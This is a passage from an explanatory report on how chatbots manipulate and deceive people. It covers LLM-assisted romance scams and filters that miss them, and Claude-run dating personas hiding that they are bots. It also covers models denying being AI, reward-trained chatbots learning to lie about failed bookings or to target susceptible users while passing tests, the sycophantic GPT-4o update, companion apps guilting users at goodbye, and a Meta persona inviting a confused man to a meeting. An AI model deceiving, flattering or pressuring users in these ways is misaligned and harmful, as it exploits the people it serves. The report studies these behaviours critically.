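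For *From Awareness to Practice*, Gumusel, Yan and Otenen (2026) surveyed 267 users in the US, recruiting them partly through social media and their own contacts. These users were very cautious about sharing credit card, social security and phone numbers, but more willing to share their preferences and facts about their relationships. Their caution helps against card fraud, but it wouldn't have helped Nora, who gave away no numbers.

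Disclosing sensitive information can also be a sensible decision, because a chatbot may need it to give a useful answer. It can't improve a CV without seeing the person's work history, or say much about a rash without hearing about it. *Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 211 UK users and found that many struggled to balance privacy against getting a useful answer.

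This is why it matters whether a user volunteers information or a chatbot leads her to give it. Nora volunteered that her divorce was keeping her awake. The chatbot led her to mention the ferry and her starting date by asking questions while hiding their real purpose. In the King's College experiment, the details people gave the ordinary chatbots are a rough measure of what people volunteer, and the extra details the other chatbots collected are a rough measure of what people are led to reveal.

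A chatbot can lead people to reveal personal information without manipulating them. One that asks outright gives people a fair chance to see what it is doing, and many participants did see it and lied. The sympathetic version fits the definition of manipulation better, because it won people's trust by promising confidentiality, which a real data thief would not intend to keep. Neither version harmed the participants as a thief might, since the data stayed on the university's own computers.

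### What companies do with conversations

People usually give a chatbot information for one purpose, but the company that runs the chatbot may use it for several others. According to Malki and colleagues, companies can keep conversations for long periods, let developers read them, and use them to train later models. A model may memorise parts of its training text and later reproduce them for another user.

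Most of the regular users Grosse and Ebert questioned didn't know that companies could train models on their conversations or that they could opt out, and only 7% of people surveyed by Malki and colleagues had opted out. Many users also believed that a model could unlearn their information. Deleting a conversation may remove it from the company's records, but traces can remain in any model already trained on it, and retraining a model from scratch for every deletion request would be impractical.

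Conversations can also become public. In August 2025, Desmarais reported that private ChatGPT conversations had appeared in Google's search results, some with very personal details about addiction, abuse or mental health. She says companies' other reasons for collecting this data include personalised answers, notifications and internal market research.

Companies that use conversations to choose advertisements, as Meta and OpenAI do, have a further reason to want people to confide in their chatbots. If Nora told such a chatbot that she couldn't sleep, the company could show her advertisements for mattresses or sleeping tablets, even if the chatbot had asked her no leading questions.

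## What happens when the chatbot is working for a scammer?

A scammer can write a system prompt as easily as a shop can, and can also keep the target from finding out that there is a chatbot at all. Romance-baiting is a fraud that depends heavily on conversation. Someone befriends or courts a stranger by text for weeks or months, then steers them into a fake investment. (Many people know it as "pig butchering", a name some researchers avoid because it degrades the victims.)

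### Three stages, and who does them

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2026) divides the scam into a hook, a line and a sinker. For the hook, suppose Nora gets a text from an unknown number asking if she is still coming on Saturday. She replies that it's the wrong number, the sender apologises, and they start chatting. In the first few conversations, the scammer asks friendly questions about her job, family and investments, the kind that also draw personal details out of chatbot users. If she seems poor, suspicious or slow to reply, he drops her.

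The "line" stage lasts for weeks or months. "Daniel" asks the victim how she slept, remembers her school concert and occasionally mentions how well his investments are doing. In the "sinker" stage, he helps her open an account on a trading website that the scammers control. The site shows a profit and lets her withdraw a little, so she pays in more. When she tries to take out the rest, the scammers invent fees or freeze the account. Victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

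Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers interviewed five victims and 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level workers, mostly survivors of human trafficking, and the other 30 included managers, money launderers and AI specialists. In one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked only on the hook and the line. Once a victim trusted them, these workers had to pass the conversation to a manager. Most of the insiders (127 of 145) described handovers like this.

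The paper's abstract applies the 87% to scam labour in general, although it comes from that single operation. The workers' accounts support the point that most of the job is routine. One said that managers supplied scripts and "we just had to copy and paste". A language model can ask about someone's lunch and keep a made-up life story consistent. The sinker is shorter and harder to automate, because the scammer has to respond to a victim's doubts while running a fake website and laundering the money. Insiders said it was too valuable to risk on a machine.

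### What the models do now

In late 2024 the researchers began asking insiders about AI, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT every day. They used it to polish their writing, translate it, and draft replies based on a victim's earlier messages. Some operations were testing whether one worker could handle several AI-written conversations at once. Nobody described a chatbot that handled the whole trust-building stage alone.

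On 31 July 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) described a network of ChatGPT accounts that was probably based in or around Poipet, a Cambodian city that news reports have often linked to scam compounds. Its schemes included romance scams, fake investments, nonexistent gambling bonuses, and posing as police to demand fines. The table shows what the models did and what people did.

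| Task | What the models produced | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Advertisements, social media posts and material for fake profiles | Ran the profiles and approached people |
| Talking to them | Drafts and translations of messages | Chose the scheme and kept the conversation going |
| Backing up the story | Images of forged passports, legal notices and trading screens | Presented these as genuine |
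| Getting the money | Some of the wording, probably | Told victims to pay and asked for screenshots of the transfers |
| Running the business | Staff announcements, translations and paperwork | Recruited workers, fined them and kept track of their debts |

OpenAI does not describe any chatbot in Poipet that talked to targets by itself. Based on the scammers' messages, it estimates that the scammers may have dealt with hundreds of targets. Some of the messages mention victims losing thousands of dollars, though OpenAI could not verify these losses. Others mention detention and escape attempts, so some of the scammers may have been held captive.

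An earlier case was more automated. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) described a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia with both an automated chatbot and messages that workers wrote using ChatGPT. According to Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns*, the agency set the men "missions" that required larger and larger payments. It also had OpenAI's models write reports estimating how much each man would pay. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) described a network that used the company's models only to translate and write short comments.

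These cases involve different groups, and Poipet, the latest, was less automated than the dating agency, so they don't show steady progress towards automation. OpenAI also sees only the scammers who use its models. A gang that runs a freely downloadable model on its own computers wouldn't appear in any company's report.

Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main obstacle to automation, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for access to a company's model. Some compounds also make money by ransoming their workers. One former worker said his family had paid $40,000 to get him out of Myanmar. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, suggests in Greenberg's *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (2026) that the gangs may not yet feel forced to automate. Cheaper models could change that, and so could more police raids, because chatbots don't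 need dormitories that investigators could find.

### A week of texting

In early 2025 Gressel and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could build the trust without human help. They told volunteers the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. The volunteers thought both partners were people, but one was an AI agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

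The researchers built software around the model because an ordinary chatbot would have revealed itself by replying instantly in neat paragraphs and never writing first. The software made its messages look hastily typed and sometimes restarted a chat that had gone quiet. The agent had an invented identity, such as a 31-year-old programmer in Mumbai, and a plan for each day. In the plan, which Gressel and colleagues give in a 2025 version of the paper, the persona was ill and needed sympathy on the fourth day. It mentioned helping a friend improve an app on the fifth day and asked the volunteer to install that app on the seventh. The human partner made a similar request, but for a puzzle game.

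Twenty-two people finished the study. The AI agent got 46% of them to install its app, and the human partners got 18%. On a five-point scale of trust, the AI averaged 3.78 and the humans averaged 3.31. The AI's lead was clearest on questions about feeling listened to and connected. On questions about reliability, such as whether the partner would keep a promise, the difference could be due to chance.

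Volunteers also sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI. One called its company "almost addictive", and another praised it as a good listener.

### What can 22 people show?

The paper gives the results for the app requests only as percentages. The most likely counts are ten and four people out of 22, which would be 45.5% and 18.2%. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant but don't report a statistical test.

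Everyone got both requests, so a rough test of the difference looks at the people who agreed to only one. If the four who installed the human's game also installed the AI's app, then six people agreed only to the AI's request and nobody agreed only to the human's. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 3% of the time. If none of the four installed the AI's app, the split would be ten to four, and the figure would be about 18%. By the usual 5% standard, the result is significant only if all four installed both.

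The two requests also differed, since one was to do a favour for a new friend by trying an app they had worked on, and the other was only a suggestion to install a puzzle game. The researchers used different apps so that volunteers wouldn't notice two matching requests. They could have controlled for the difference by swapping the apps between the partners for half of the volunteers.

According to the paper, the human partners were people from the lead author's university who had six hours of training and did the texting as part of their jobs, although Greenberg calls the human partner an expert in romance scams. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that a real scammer would probably have done better, so the experiment doesn't establish that AI is better at this than professional scammers.

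Ten of the 32 people who started the main study dropped out, which the researchers attributed to lack of time or interest. Those who found the chats dull may have left, leaving the volunteers who enjoyed them. The volunteers also had good reason to feel safe, since their partners introduced themselves as part of the study team. The chats were platonic and nobody asked for money. The 46% therefore measures how many people will install a harmless app for a partner they have known for a week in a university study, which is a much smaller risk than handing over their savings.

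The study better supports a simpler claim, that a model from early 2025 could pass as human for a week with people who weren't expecting a machine. According to Greenberg, only one of the 22 realized without help that it was a machine. When the agent forgot a volunteer's name or introduced itself twice, apologizing for being forgetful was enough for it to keep passing as human. A small study can show that this is possible, but not how often it would work over several months with people who are free to stop replying.

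### Why the safety filters found nothing wrong

Companies that build on language models often use a separate program, called a filter, to check messages for harmful content. Gressel and colleagues tested three such filters on made-up scam conversations, 250 of each type. The romance-baiting conversations each covered seven days of chat and stopped before any request for money. A language model wrote them, partly because the researchers couldn't ethically send victims' real messages to outside companies. Three experts on the scam reviewed 40% of them.

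The table shows the share of conversations in which each filter flagged at least one message.

| Filter | Tax scams | Overpayment scams | Romance-baiting | Ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Guard 3 | 97.6% | 75.6% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| OpenAI's Moderation API | 0% | 0% | 18.8% | 0.4% |
| Google's Perspective API | 0% | 0% | 1.6% | 0% |

The paper's headline result is that the filters detected 0.0% of the romance-baiting conversations. The filters did flag some, but the researchers read the flagged messages and judged every one to be a false alarm. For example, one filter classed a message as harassment because it said "I'm rooting for your awkwardness".

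OpenAI's and Google's filters mainly detect abusive language, so they missed every kind of scam. Llama Guard did well on the tax scams, in which the caller threatens the victim and demands quick payment. It failed on romance-baiting because the scammer sends the same innocent messages a friend would, such as asking whether someone slept well. A filter that blocked these messages would also block many messages between real friends.

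Looking at the whole conversation might help detect these scams. Gressel and colleagues suggest watching for intimacy that grows unusually fast and then turns to money. But if a person takes over from the chatbot just before the request for money, as Mirsky expects, the company that supplies the model will see only the messages that build the friendship. The messaging service carries both parts of the conversation, but scammers commonly move their targets to encrypted apps early on.

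Anthropic told Greenberg in July 2026 that the study didn't reflect its current protections. The company said it had added fraud detection and now tested each model on simulated romance scams before launch, and that Claude Opus 5 had responded appropriately in 97% of cases. The researchers replied that these simulations probably included the request for money. If so, they don't measure how well the model handles the weeks of friendly chat before that request.

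### Dating apps full of chatbots

Two months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described a case in which chatbots wrote most of the messages. A studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps aimed at users in the US and advertised them as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 personas running on Claude sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, an average of around 500 messages per persona and at most about 94 per user.

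About three in four profiles were Claude personas. The rest belonged to real people whom the studio paid for each message, video call and social media follow. These people mainly did things that Claude couldn't, and they chose from three replies suggested by a smaller model. Users had a limited allowance of messages and bought coins to send more. The software also generated fake likes and profile visits, and tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

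The system prompt instructed each persona never to disclose that it was automated and to deflect requests for photos or video calls. But Anthropic says the prompt resembled one for an ordinary role-play or companion chatbot, and nothing in any single conversation revealed the coins or the false advertising. Claude stayed in character in nearly every conversation Anthropic sampled. In a few, users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, and Claude noted the harm in its reasoning but still replied as the persona.

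All these figures come from the company whose model the studio used, and outsiders can't check them. They also leave out how many people paid, or how much. CNA's *‘They did actually feel real’* gives two examples of what users spent on Romi, one of the apps. Max Aurel, a logistics worker in Chicago, got a video call from a woman within a minute of joining. It cut off after two minutes with a request to buy credits, and he spent $2. A construction worker in Texas took out a $40 monthly subscription and found that $10 of coins lasted about ten minutes of texting. He asked every match for a date or a video call, but they all preferred to stay on the app. He cancelled after a week.

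### A scam or a deceptive product?

Anthropic classed the network as fraud. Ma Rui, a technology analyst, told CNA that it differed from romance scams because its apps aimed to keep people chatting rather than to take $20,000 from someone's retirement account. Brian Hanley of the Global Anti-Scam Alliance was more troubled by it because the deception came from the product, not from a criminal who had joined a legitimate dating site.

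The business model is older than the chatbots. In July 2026, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) reported on a group of dating sites that charge per message. Women told ICIJ that they had paid for every text and emoji they exchanged with attractive men. The men used the sites for free and, the women said, had no interest in a relationship. Chinese courts have treated similar conduct by individuals as fraud. In July 2025, one court jailed a chat worker for 15 months after she gave a false name, age and marital status and hinted at marriage to keep a man paying. He spent about $5,500.

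"Fraud" also seems the better word for the Romi network. Some people knowingly pay to talk to an AI companion, so the studio could have sold the same conversations honestly, but it advertised human company. Both of the users CNA interviewed said they had wanted a real person. Even the real people on the app weren't necessarily looking for a date, since the studio was paying them to chat. By the definitions used for Nora's vacuum cleaner, this was deception, because the users' false belief served the operator's goal and was the reason they paid.

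Ma's distinction is still useful for judging the harm. Losing $40 and a week of hope is much less serious than losing a pension. But small payments are harder to stop, because a bank that would question a $20,000 transfer has no reason to notice a $10 purchase in an app. If a fifth of the 25,000 users had each spent $40, the studio would have taken $200,000, and hardly any of those users would have thought their loss worth reporting to the police.

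### Victims who don't know there is a chatbot

Most targets of an automated romance scam don't consider that they might be talking to a machine, so general advice to be sceptical of chatbots won't occur to them when they need it. Nora knew she was talking to a shop's chatbot when she asked about vacuum cleaners, and could allow for that. Participants in the fundraising experiment with Claude at least knew that their partner might be a machine.

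Users who don't know they are talking to a chatbot can also misread what its messages mean. If a busy man texts Nora every morning for two months, she can reasonably take it as a sign that he cares about her, because it takes him time and attention. A scammer can use a chatbot to send the same message to thousands of people with almost no effort, so those texts aren't evidence that the sender cares about her.

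After learning that one of their two chat partners had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers in the WhatsApp study correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, since people reinterpret oddities after learning the truth. The task was also much easier than a victim's, because the volunteers could compare the AI with a human and knew that exactly one was artificial. The result still suggests that a specific warning at the right moment might help.

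Users can't reliably identify a chatbot by asking whether it is one. The researchers gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 the persona from their experiment and asked each model five questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times per question. All three models denied being a bot every time. One volunteer in the experiment had asked the agent whether it was using AI to answer, and believed its reply that it was typing between work projects.

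Greenberg reports that when the researchers repeated the test on newer models in 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro never admitted to being an AI. ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 admitted it when the questioner said that deceiving people was unethical and told them to admit it. But when simply asked, ChatGPT admitted it in fewer than half of the conversations and Claude never did. A law requiring operators to disclose that a chatbot is a machine is unlikely to help here, because criminals will ignore it.

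A cautious person who asks for a video call instead may still be fooled. The dating apps hired real people to take those calls, and workers in the scam compounds use software that replaces their faces with the persona's.

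## Do chatbots manipulate people without being told to?

The shop, the wellbeing app and the dating studio all gave their chatbots instructions that led the chatbots to mislead people. Chatbots can also flatter, pressure or deceive users without being told to. In Akbulut and colleagues' policy experiments, 8.8% of replies contained manipulative cues even when the chatbot was told not to deceive people, though it did have a covert goal. One cause is training that rewards chatbots for pleasing people or keeping them talking.

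### How ratings can reward a wrong answer

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that makes highly rated replies more likely. The scores can come from paid raters, another model, or users who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. A thumbs-up doesn't record why someone liked a reply, so a clear explanation and a pleasing falsehood can earn the same reward.

Suppose Nora owes £6,000 on a credit card that charges 2% interest a month. She tells a chatbot that she will pay £100 a month and clear the debt in five years, and asks if that makes sense. She has forgotten the interest, which comes to £120 in the first month, so her debt would grow. A correct reply tells her this, while a flattering one praises her discipline and agrees that she will be free of debt in five years.

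Suppose 100 people with the same plan see each reply. A thumbs-up counts as 1, a thumbs-down as −1 and no vote as 0.

| Reply | Thumbs up | Thumbs down | No vote | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30 | 20 | 50 | 0.10 |
| Flattering | 45 | 5 | 50 | 0.40 |

These figures are invented, but the reasons behind them are common. Some people vote down bad news, and few notice the mistake in the flattering reply because they vote within seconds, while the debt takes months to grow. If votes were the only reward, training would reinforce the wrong answer.

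Developers usually combine several rewards. If a correct answer also earned a bonus of 0.5, the correct reply would score 0.60 and the flattering reply 0.40. With a bonus of 0.2, the correct reply would score only 0.30, less than the flattering one. The flattering reply scores higher whenever the bonus is below 0.30, the difference between the two average votes, so a developer can end up with a flattering chatbot by setting the bonus slightly too low.

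Rewarding continued use has the same weakness. Nora may be more likely to return to a chatbot that praised her plan than to one that told her she was going further into debt.

### Learning whom to mislead

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training on user ratings can produce worse behavior, including manipulation and deception. They started with a small version of Meta's Llama 3 that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the chatbot on those ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the cycle.

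One set of simulated users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool always returned an error the users couldn't see. They tended to react badly when the chatbot mentioned the error. After training, the chatbot often told them the booking had succeeded, or tried to put them off the trip, for instance by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. Other simulated users told a therapy chatbot they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and rewarded it for supporting them. The chatbot learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training.

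Most real people probably wouldn't reward a therapist for that. So the researchers made most of the therapy users independent-minded people who preferred sound advice, and the rest people who would approve of harmful advice. Even when that minority was 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions of the 2% originally hinted that they were gullible, but the result held without that hint.

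An example shows why such a small group matters. Suppose 98 people in 100 score good advice at 0.5 and bad advice at −0.5, and the other two do the reverse. Giving everyone good advice averages 0.48, and giving everyone bad advice averages −0.48. Giving the 98 good advice and the two bad advice averages 0.50, the highest score possible. Training will push towards this policy if the conversation contains enough clues to tell the two groups apart.

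A model can manipulate users more easily than it can manipulate paid raters, because a user's messages may reveal that she is lonely, credulous or drunk. The model usually has no information about the rater who will judge a reply, so it can only exploit weaknesses that raters share.

Standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language mostly failed to detect the problem. The manipulative chatbots often scored about the same as the original model, and the version trained with 2% susceptible users showed no difference. This makes sense because a chatbot that misbehaves only with certain people will pass a test that doesn't include them.

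Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent harmful behavior. They first added ordinary safety training, up to 75% of the data, but this did little to stop the therapy chatbot's harmful advice. They also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking test, this stopped the chatbot from lying about the booking, but it learned to talk people out of booking instead, which is harder to catch.

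The researchers also had some models write out their reasoning before replying. The trained therapy models nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. A developer reading this reasoning would sometimes have found the models openly willing to deceive users for the users' own good, but would rarely have found a plainly harmful motive. Written reasoning may not reflect what produces a reply, so these passages don't show whether the models intended to manipulate anyone.

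All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed their reactions. The experiments therefore show how training on such feedback affects a model, not how often real people give it. The models were also small and dated from 2024, though the same problem appeared in a larger Google model with 27 billion parameters.

Research with real people supports part of the finding. Williams and colleagues cite a study from the same year by Wen and others, in which training on human ratings led models to mislead their raters about factual and coding questions. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Liang and others, which found that training on human feedback can lead a model to recommend a product despite having negative or uncertain information about it. A shopper could therefore get an overly positive description from a chatbot that has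 no sponsor.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's models, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

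OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes and, among other changes, adjusted how the model used memory and recent data. The company initially thought that each change had looked useful alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the credit card example, this would be like adding the votes while cutting the bonus for correct answers.

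OpenAI's checks before the release mostly gave good results, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. This was weak reassurance, because user approval had also been part of the problem in training. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

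The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company had noticed that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the system prompt, which it says reduced much of the harm. Changing the system prompt can therefore partly suppress behavior a model learned in training. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI said in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*). This fits the theory well, but OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated the effect of the votes from that of the other changes, or figures for how many people acted on the model's bad advice. The episode is strong evidence that a developer can accidentally make a widely used chatbot more sycophantic, but much weaker evidence about which change was responsible or who was harmed.

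OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and would hold back a model over its behaviour even if users seemed to like it.

### When users try to say goodbye

Companies that make companion apps usually earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertisements, so they have a direct interest in keeping people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what six of these apps did when a user tried to leave.

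The researchers held 200 short conversations with each app. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges and then sent a goodbye from a prepared list. Two researchers checked each reply for emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss, or refusing to let them go. They found it in 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai, 13.5% on Chai, and none on Flourish, a wellbeing app.

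The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps, and including Flourish lowers it to 31%. The researchers wrote the goodbyes, so only the chatbots' replies were real, although the abstract calls these "real farewells".

Only 12% to 23% of conversations in three other datasets included a farewell, though longer conversations included one more often. If these rates also applied to the five apps, between 4% and 9% of conversations would include a manipulative reply to a goodbye. The people who talk most would probably see the most of these replies.

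To test whether the replies worked, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion chatbot running on GPT-4. Each person then had to send a goodbye and received one of six replies, five of them modelled on the apps' replies. After that, they could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average further messages | Average further seconds |
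|---|---|---|
| A polite farewell | 0.23 | 16 |
| "I exist solely for you", and a plea to stay | 0.93 | 42 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 0.98 | 43 |
| A complaint that the user hasn't answered | 1.46 | 55 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in words | 1.59 | 63 |
| A promise to say "one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the polite one. The researchers report up to 14 times more engagement, but the ratio is so large because people sent almost nothing after a polite farewell. The promise of one more thing kept people for an extra 82 seconds on average. It may have outperformed the other manipulative replies partly because anyone who wanted to hear the one more thing had to ask for it.

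Curiosity explained some of the effect of the promise, and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In about three-quarters, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% the person responded politely, sometimes reassuring a chatbot that had just pleaded with them.

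In a second experiment, the promise worked about as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so it doesn't seem to depend on an established relationship. Pleas and guilt might depend on one. Nobody in these experiments had known Jessie for more than fifteen minutes, and a person who has talked to the same companion for a year may find a plea much harder to ignore.

De Freitas and colleagues then showed the replies to 1,137 other people and asked how they would react. The plea and the grabbed arm made people more inclined to stop using the app, warn others about it and hold the company responsible. The promise of one more thing had no detectable effect on any of these. People rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, so they seem to have noticed it and not minded much, although the researchers suggest that it escapes notice. A company that tracked only usage and complaints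 would have reason to keep it.

The promise changed what people did, and it was manipulative if Jessie had nothing worth adding. The harm in the experiment was about a minute of people's time, which the researchers paid for. It matters more whether daily pleas make people lonelier, poorer or less able to stop, but those effects can't be measured in a single session.

### Big sis Billie

A companion chatbot can do far more damage if the user believes it is a person. The Reuters report *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) describes the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef from New Jersey. He had suffered a stroke in 2017, and by early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion. He had recently got lost near his home, and his wife had booked a dementia screening.

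On Facebook Messenger he chatted with "Big sis Billie", a Meta persona that introduced itself as an older sister and confidante. It was a variant of an earlier character with the likeness of the model Kendall Jenner. According to his family, who gave Reuters the transcript, the chatbot flirted from the start. It said it had feelings for him beyond sisterly love and proposed meeting in person. He asked several times if it was real. It assured him it was and gave him an address in New York and a door code.

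On 25 March 2025, his wife and children tried to persuade him not to go. That evening he fell near a car park in New Brunswick while hurrying to catch a train, and injured his head and neck. He died on 28 March after three days on life support.

The chat had opened with a notice that AI generated the messages, but the first few replies pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" remained in small type beneath the persona's name, near the blue tick Meta uses to mark a profile as authentic. When he asked directly, the chatbot contradicted both the notice and the label.

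Horwitz doesn't report that anyone told a chatbot to invite users to an address. However, he obtained Meta's standards for the staff and contractors who built and trained its chatbots. The document ran to more than 200 pages and didn't restrict chatbots from claiming to be real people or proposing to meet users. It allowed romantic role-play with adults and didn't require chatbots to give accurate information. Current and former employees told him these policies reflected the company's emphasis on engagement.

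Meta confirmed that the document was genuine but declined to comment on the death or on why it let chatbots claim to be real. It removed passages that allowed romantic conversations with children after Reuters asked about them. Four months after the death, Big sis Billie was still suggesting dates to a Reuters reporter.

The fall was an accident, but he was travelling because of the invitation, and his daughter believes he might not have gone if the chatbot hadn't claimed to be real. One case can't show how often such invitations lead to harm, but this one shows that a label can fail with the kind of person who needs it, and how a company can allow a deception without ordering it.

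### Catalogues and tests of dark patterns

A dark pattern is a design choice that leads people to act against their own interest or intention, such as making a subscription easy to start and hard to cancel. Hiniker, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for a newer kind that chatbots and other humanlike products make possible.

In May 2026 the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit in Washington, published the taxonomy by Joshi and colleagues. They collected the dark patterns that earlier researchers had described in websites, games and other products, and picked out 37 that could apply to chatbots. They sorted these into five groups: exploiting people's data, giving misleading information, reducing people's control to hold their attention, creating a false emotional connection, and pressing people to pay.

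Replika sent a user blurred "romantic selfies" and suggested that the user could view them. When the user tried, the chatbot said that perhaps they would upgrade to the paid version together one day.

The example involving data comes from the researchers' own test of Meta AI. When they told it they wanted to share a secret, it promised not to tell a soul. It couldn't keep that promise, because companies' staff and contractors may read conversations with chatbots. An example involving emotion in the taxonomy is a companion app called Cute AI, which pleaded with a user to stay and not to "leave cruelly".

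These examples show that the patterns exist, but not how common they are. Some entries are only warnings about behaviour that Joshi and colleagues had not seen, such as a chatbot threatening to delete someone's shared history unless they paid. Other entries cover behaviour that is often helpful. When ChatGPT and Claude ask for room measurements after a question about furniture, the researchers count this as extracting data, though they accept that such questions can improve the answer.

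The taxonomy describes patterns from the user's point of view, whether or not a designer intended them. Someone inspecting a product can use it as a checklist, but finding a pattern doesn't show that anybody planned it.

An earlier project, *DarkBench* (2025), is a benchmark that tests language models for dark patterns using a fixed set of prompts. Researchers can use it to compare models, which they can't do with a collection of screenshots. Its creators acknowledge that their views may have influenced which patterns they chose and how they wrote the prompts. They also warn that someone could use the benchmark to train a model to show more dark patterns.

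A tester would need to vary the user as well as the question to catch a model like the therapy chatbot, which misled only 2% of its users. For example, the tester could ask for the same advice as a confident person and as someone who says the chatbot is their only friend.

### Designed or learned?

De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the companion apps' replies came from developers' instructions, training, or both. Such replies varied between apps, and Flourish had none, which suggests they aren't inevitable. But Flourish differed from the other apps in its purpose and business model, and it may have used a different language model, so the comparison can't identify the cause.

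Besides developers and training, users can be a source of manipulative behavior, since they create many of the characters on Character.ai. The researchers picked popular characters at random on Character.ai, PolyBuzz and Talkie, so some of the attempts to keep users from leaving may have come from the characters' descriptions. Users who choose a jealous character presumably expect it to object when they leave.

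Reading the system prompt and testing the model without it would show whether instructions caused the pleading. If the pleading continued under a plain prompt, an investigator with access to the company could compare the model before and after it was trained on ratings or usage. A sharp rise in pleading after that training would suggest that the reward caused it.

Blame may depend most on what the company measured and how it responded to the results. Suppose a company tests two versions of a companion chatbot and finds that people spend longer with the second. It releases that version without asking why, and people turn out to be staying because the chatbot pleads with them to stay. The company selected the pleading even though nobody designed it. If staff then read the conversations and leave the chatbot unchanged, the company has also chosen to keep the pleading. Manipulative behavior therefore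 doesn't have to be either strictly designed or strictly learned.

Outsiders can usually test only the finished app. They can repeat their tests after each update and record sudden changes, but they rarely see the prompt, the earlier versions or the company's own measurements.

The Meta case falls between the two. The company designed a flirtatious persona and wrote standards that allowed its chatbots to claim to be human, but the particular invitation probably came from the model. Baron's idea of recklessness fits this better than a plan to deceive or an innocent mistake.

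### Is it only imitation?

One objection is that none of this is manipulation, because the model is only imitating human writing. Novels and online role-play are full of lovers who beg each other to stay, and a friend asked "can you keep a secret?" usually promises to. A chatbot that produces the same words may just be continuing a familiar scene.

This is probably right about where many of the phrases come from. The reply in which a companion grabs the user's arm reads like a line from online role-play. Williams and colleagues also say it is unclear how much of language models' sycophancy comes from training on feedback and how much was already in the human text.

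However, the changes came from training on ratings, not from imitating human text. The Llama model in their experiments had already learned from human text and rarely misbehaved in most of the tests. After training on ratings, with the human text unchanged, it lied about bookings and gave harmful advice to the people who would reward it. ChatGPT also became more sycophantic after one update and less so when OpenAI withdrew it, though that case is less clear because several things changed at once.

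Carroll and colleagues pointed out two sources of manipulation, imitation and reward. These can also work together, because reward training can make a model more often produce the pleas and lies it learned from human text. How much each source contributes in companion apps is still unknown, because nobody outside the companies has compared the models before and after this training.

Approval and engagement may not be the only rewards that matter, since an agent can also benefit from pressuring someone who is blocking its task. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that an agent had used false identities to pressure a software maintainer. Human text contains many examples of this tactic too, but the pressure on the maintainer would be just as real.

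The objection matters for deciding what to fix. If imitation were the whole cause, a developer could remove manipulative writing from the training text or tell the chatbot not to copy it. If the reward is also at fault, the developer has to change what earns a high score. A booking chatbot trained without any manipulative writing could still get a thumbs-up for falsely saying that it had booked a flight.

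## Can a chatbot mislead someone into danger by mistake?

A chatbot can also give dangerous advice when no instruction or reward encourages the falsehood. One traveller got stuck at the airport because a chatbot wrongly told her that she didn't need a visa, even though nobody had set out to deceive her.

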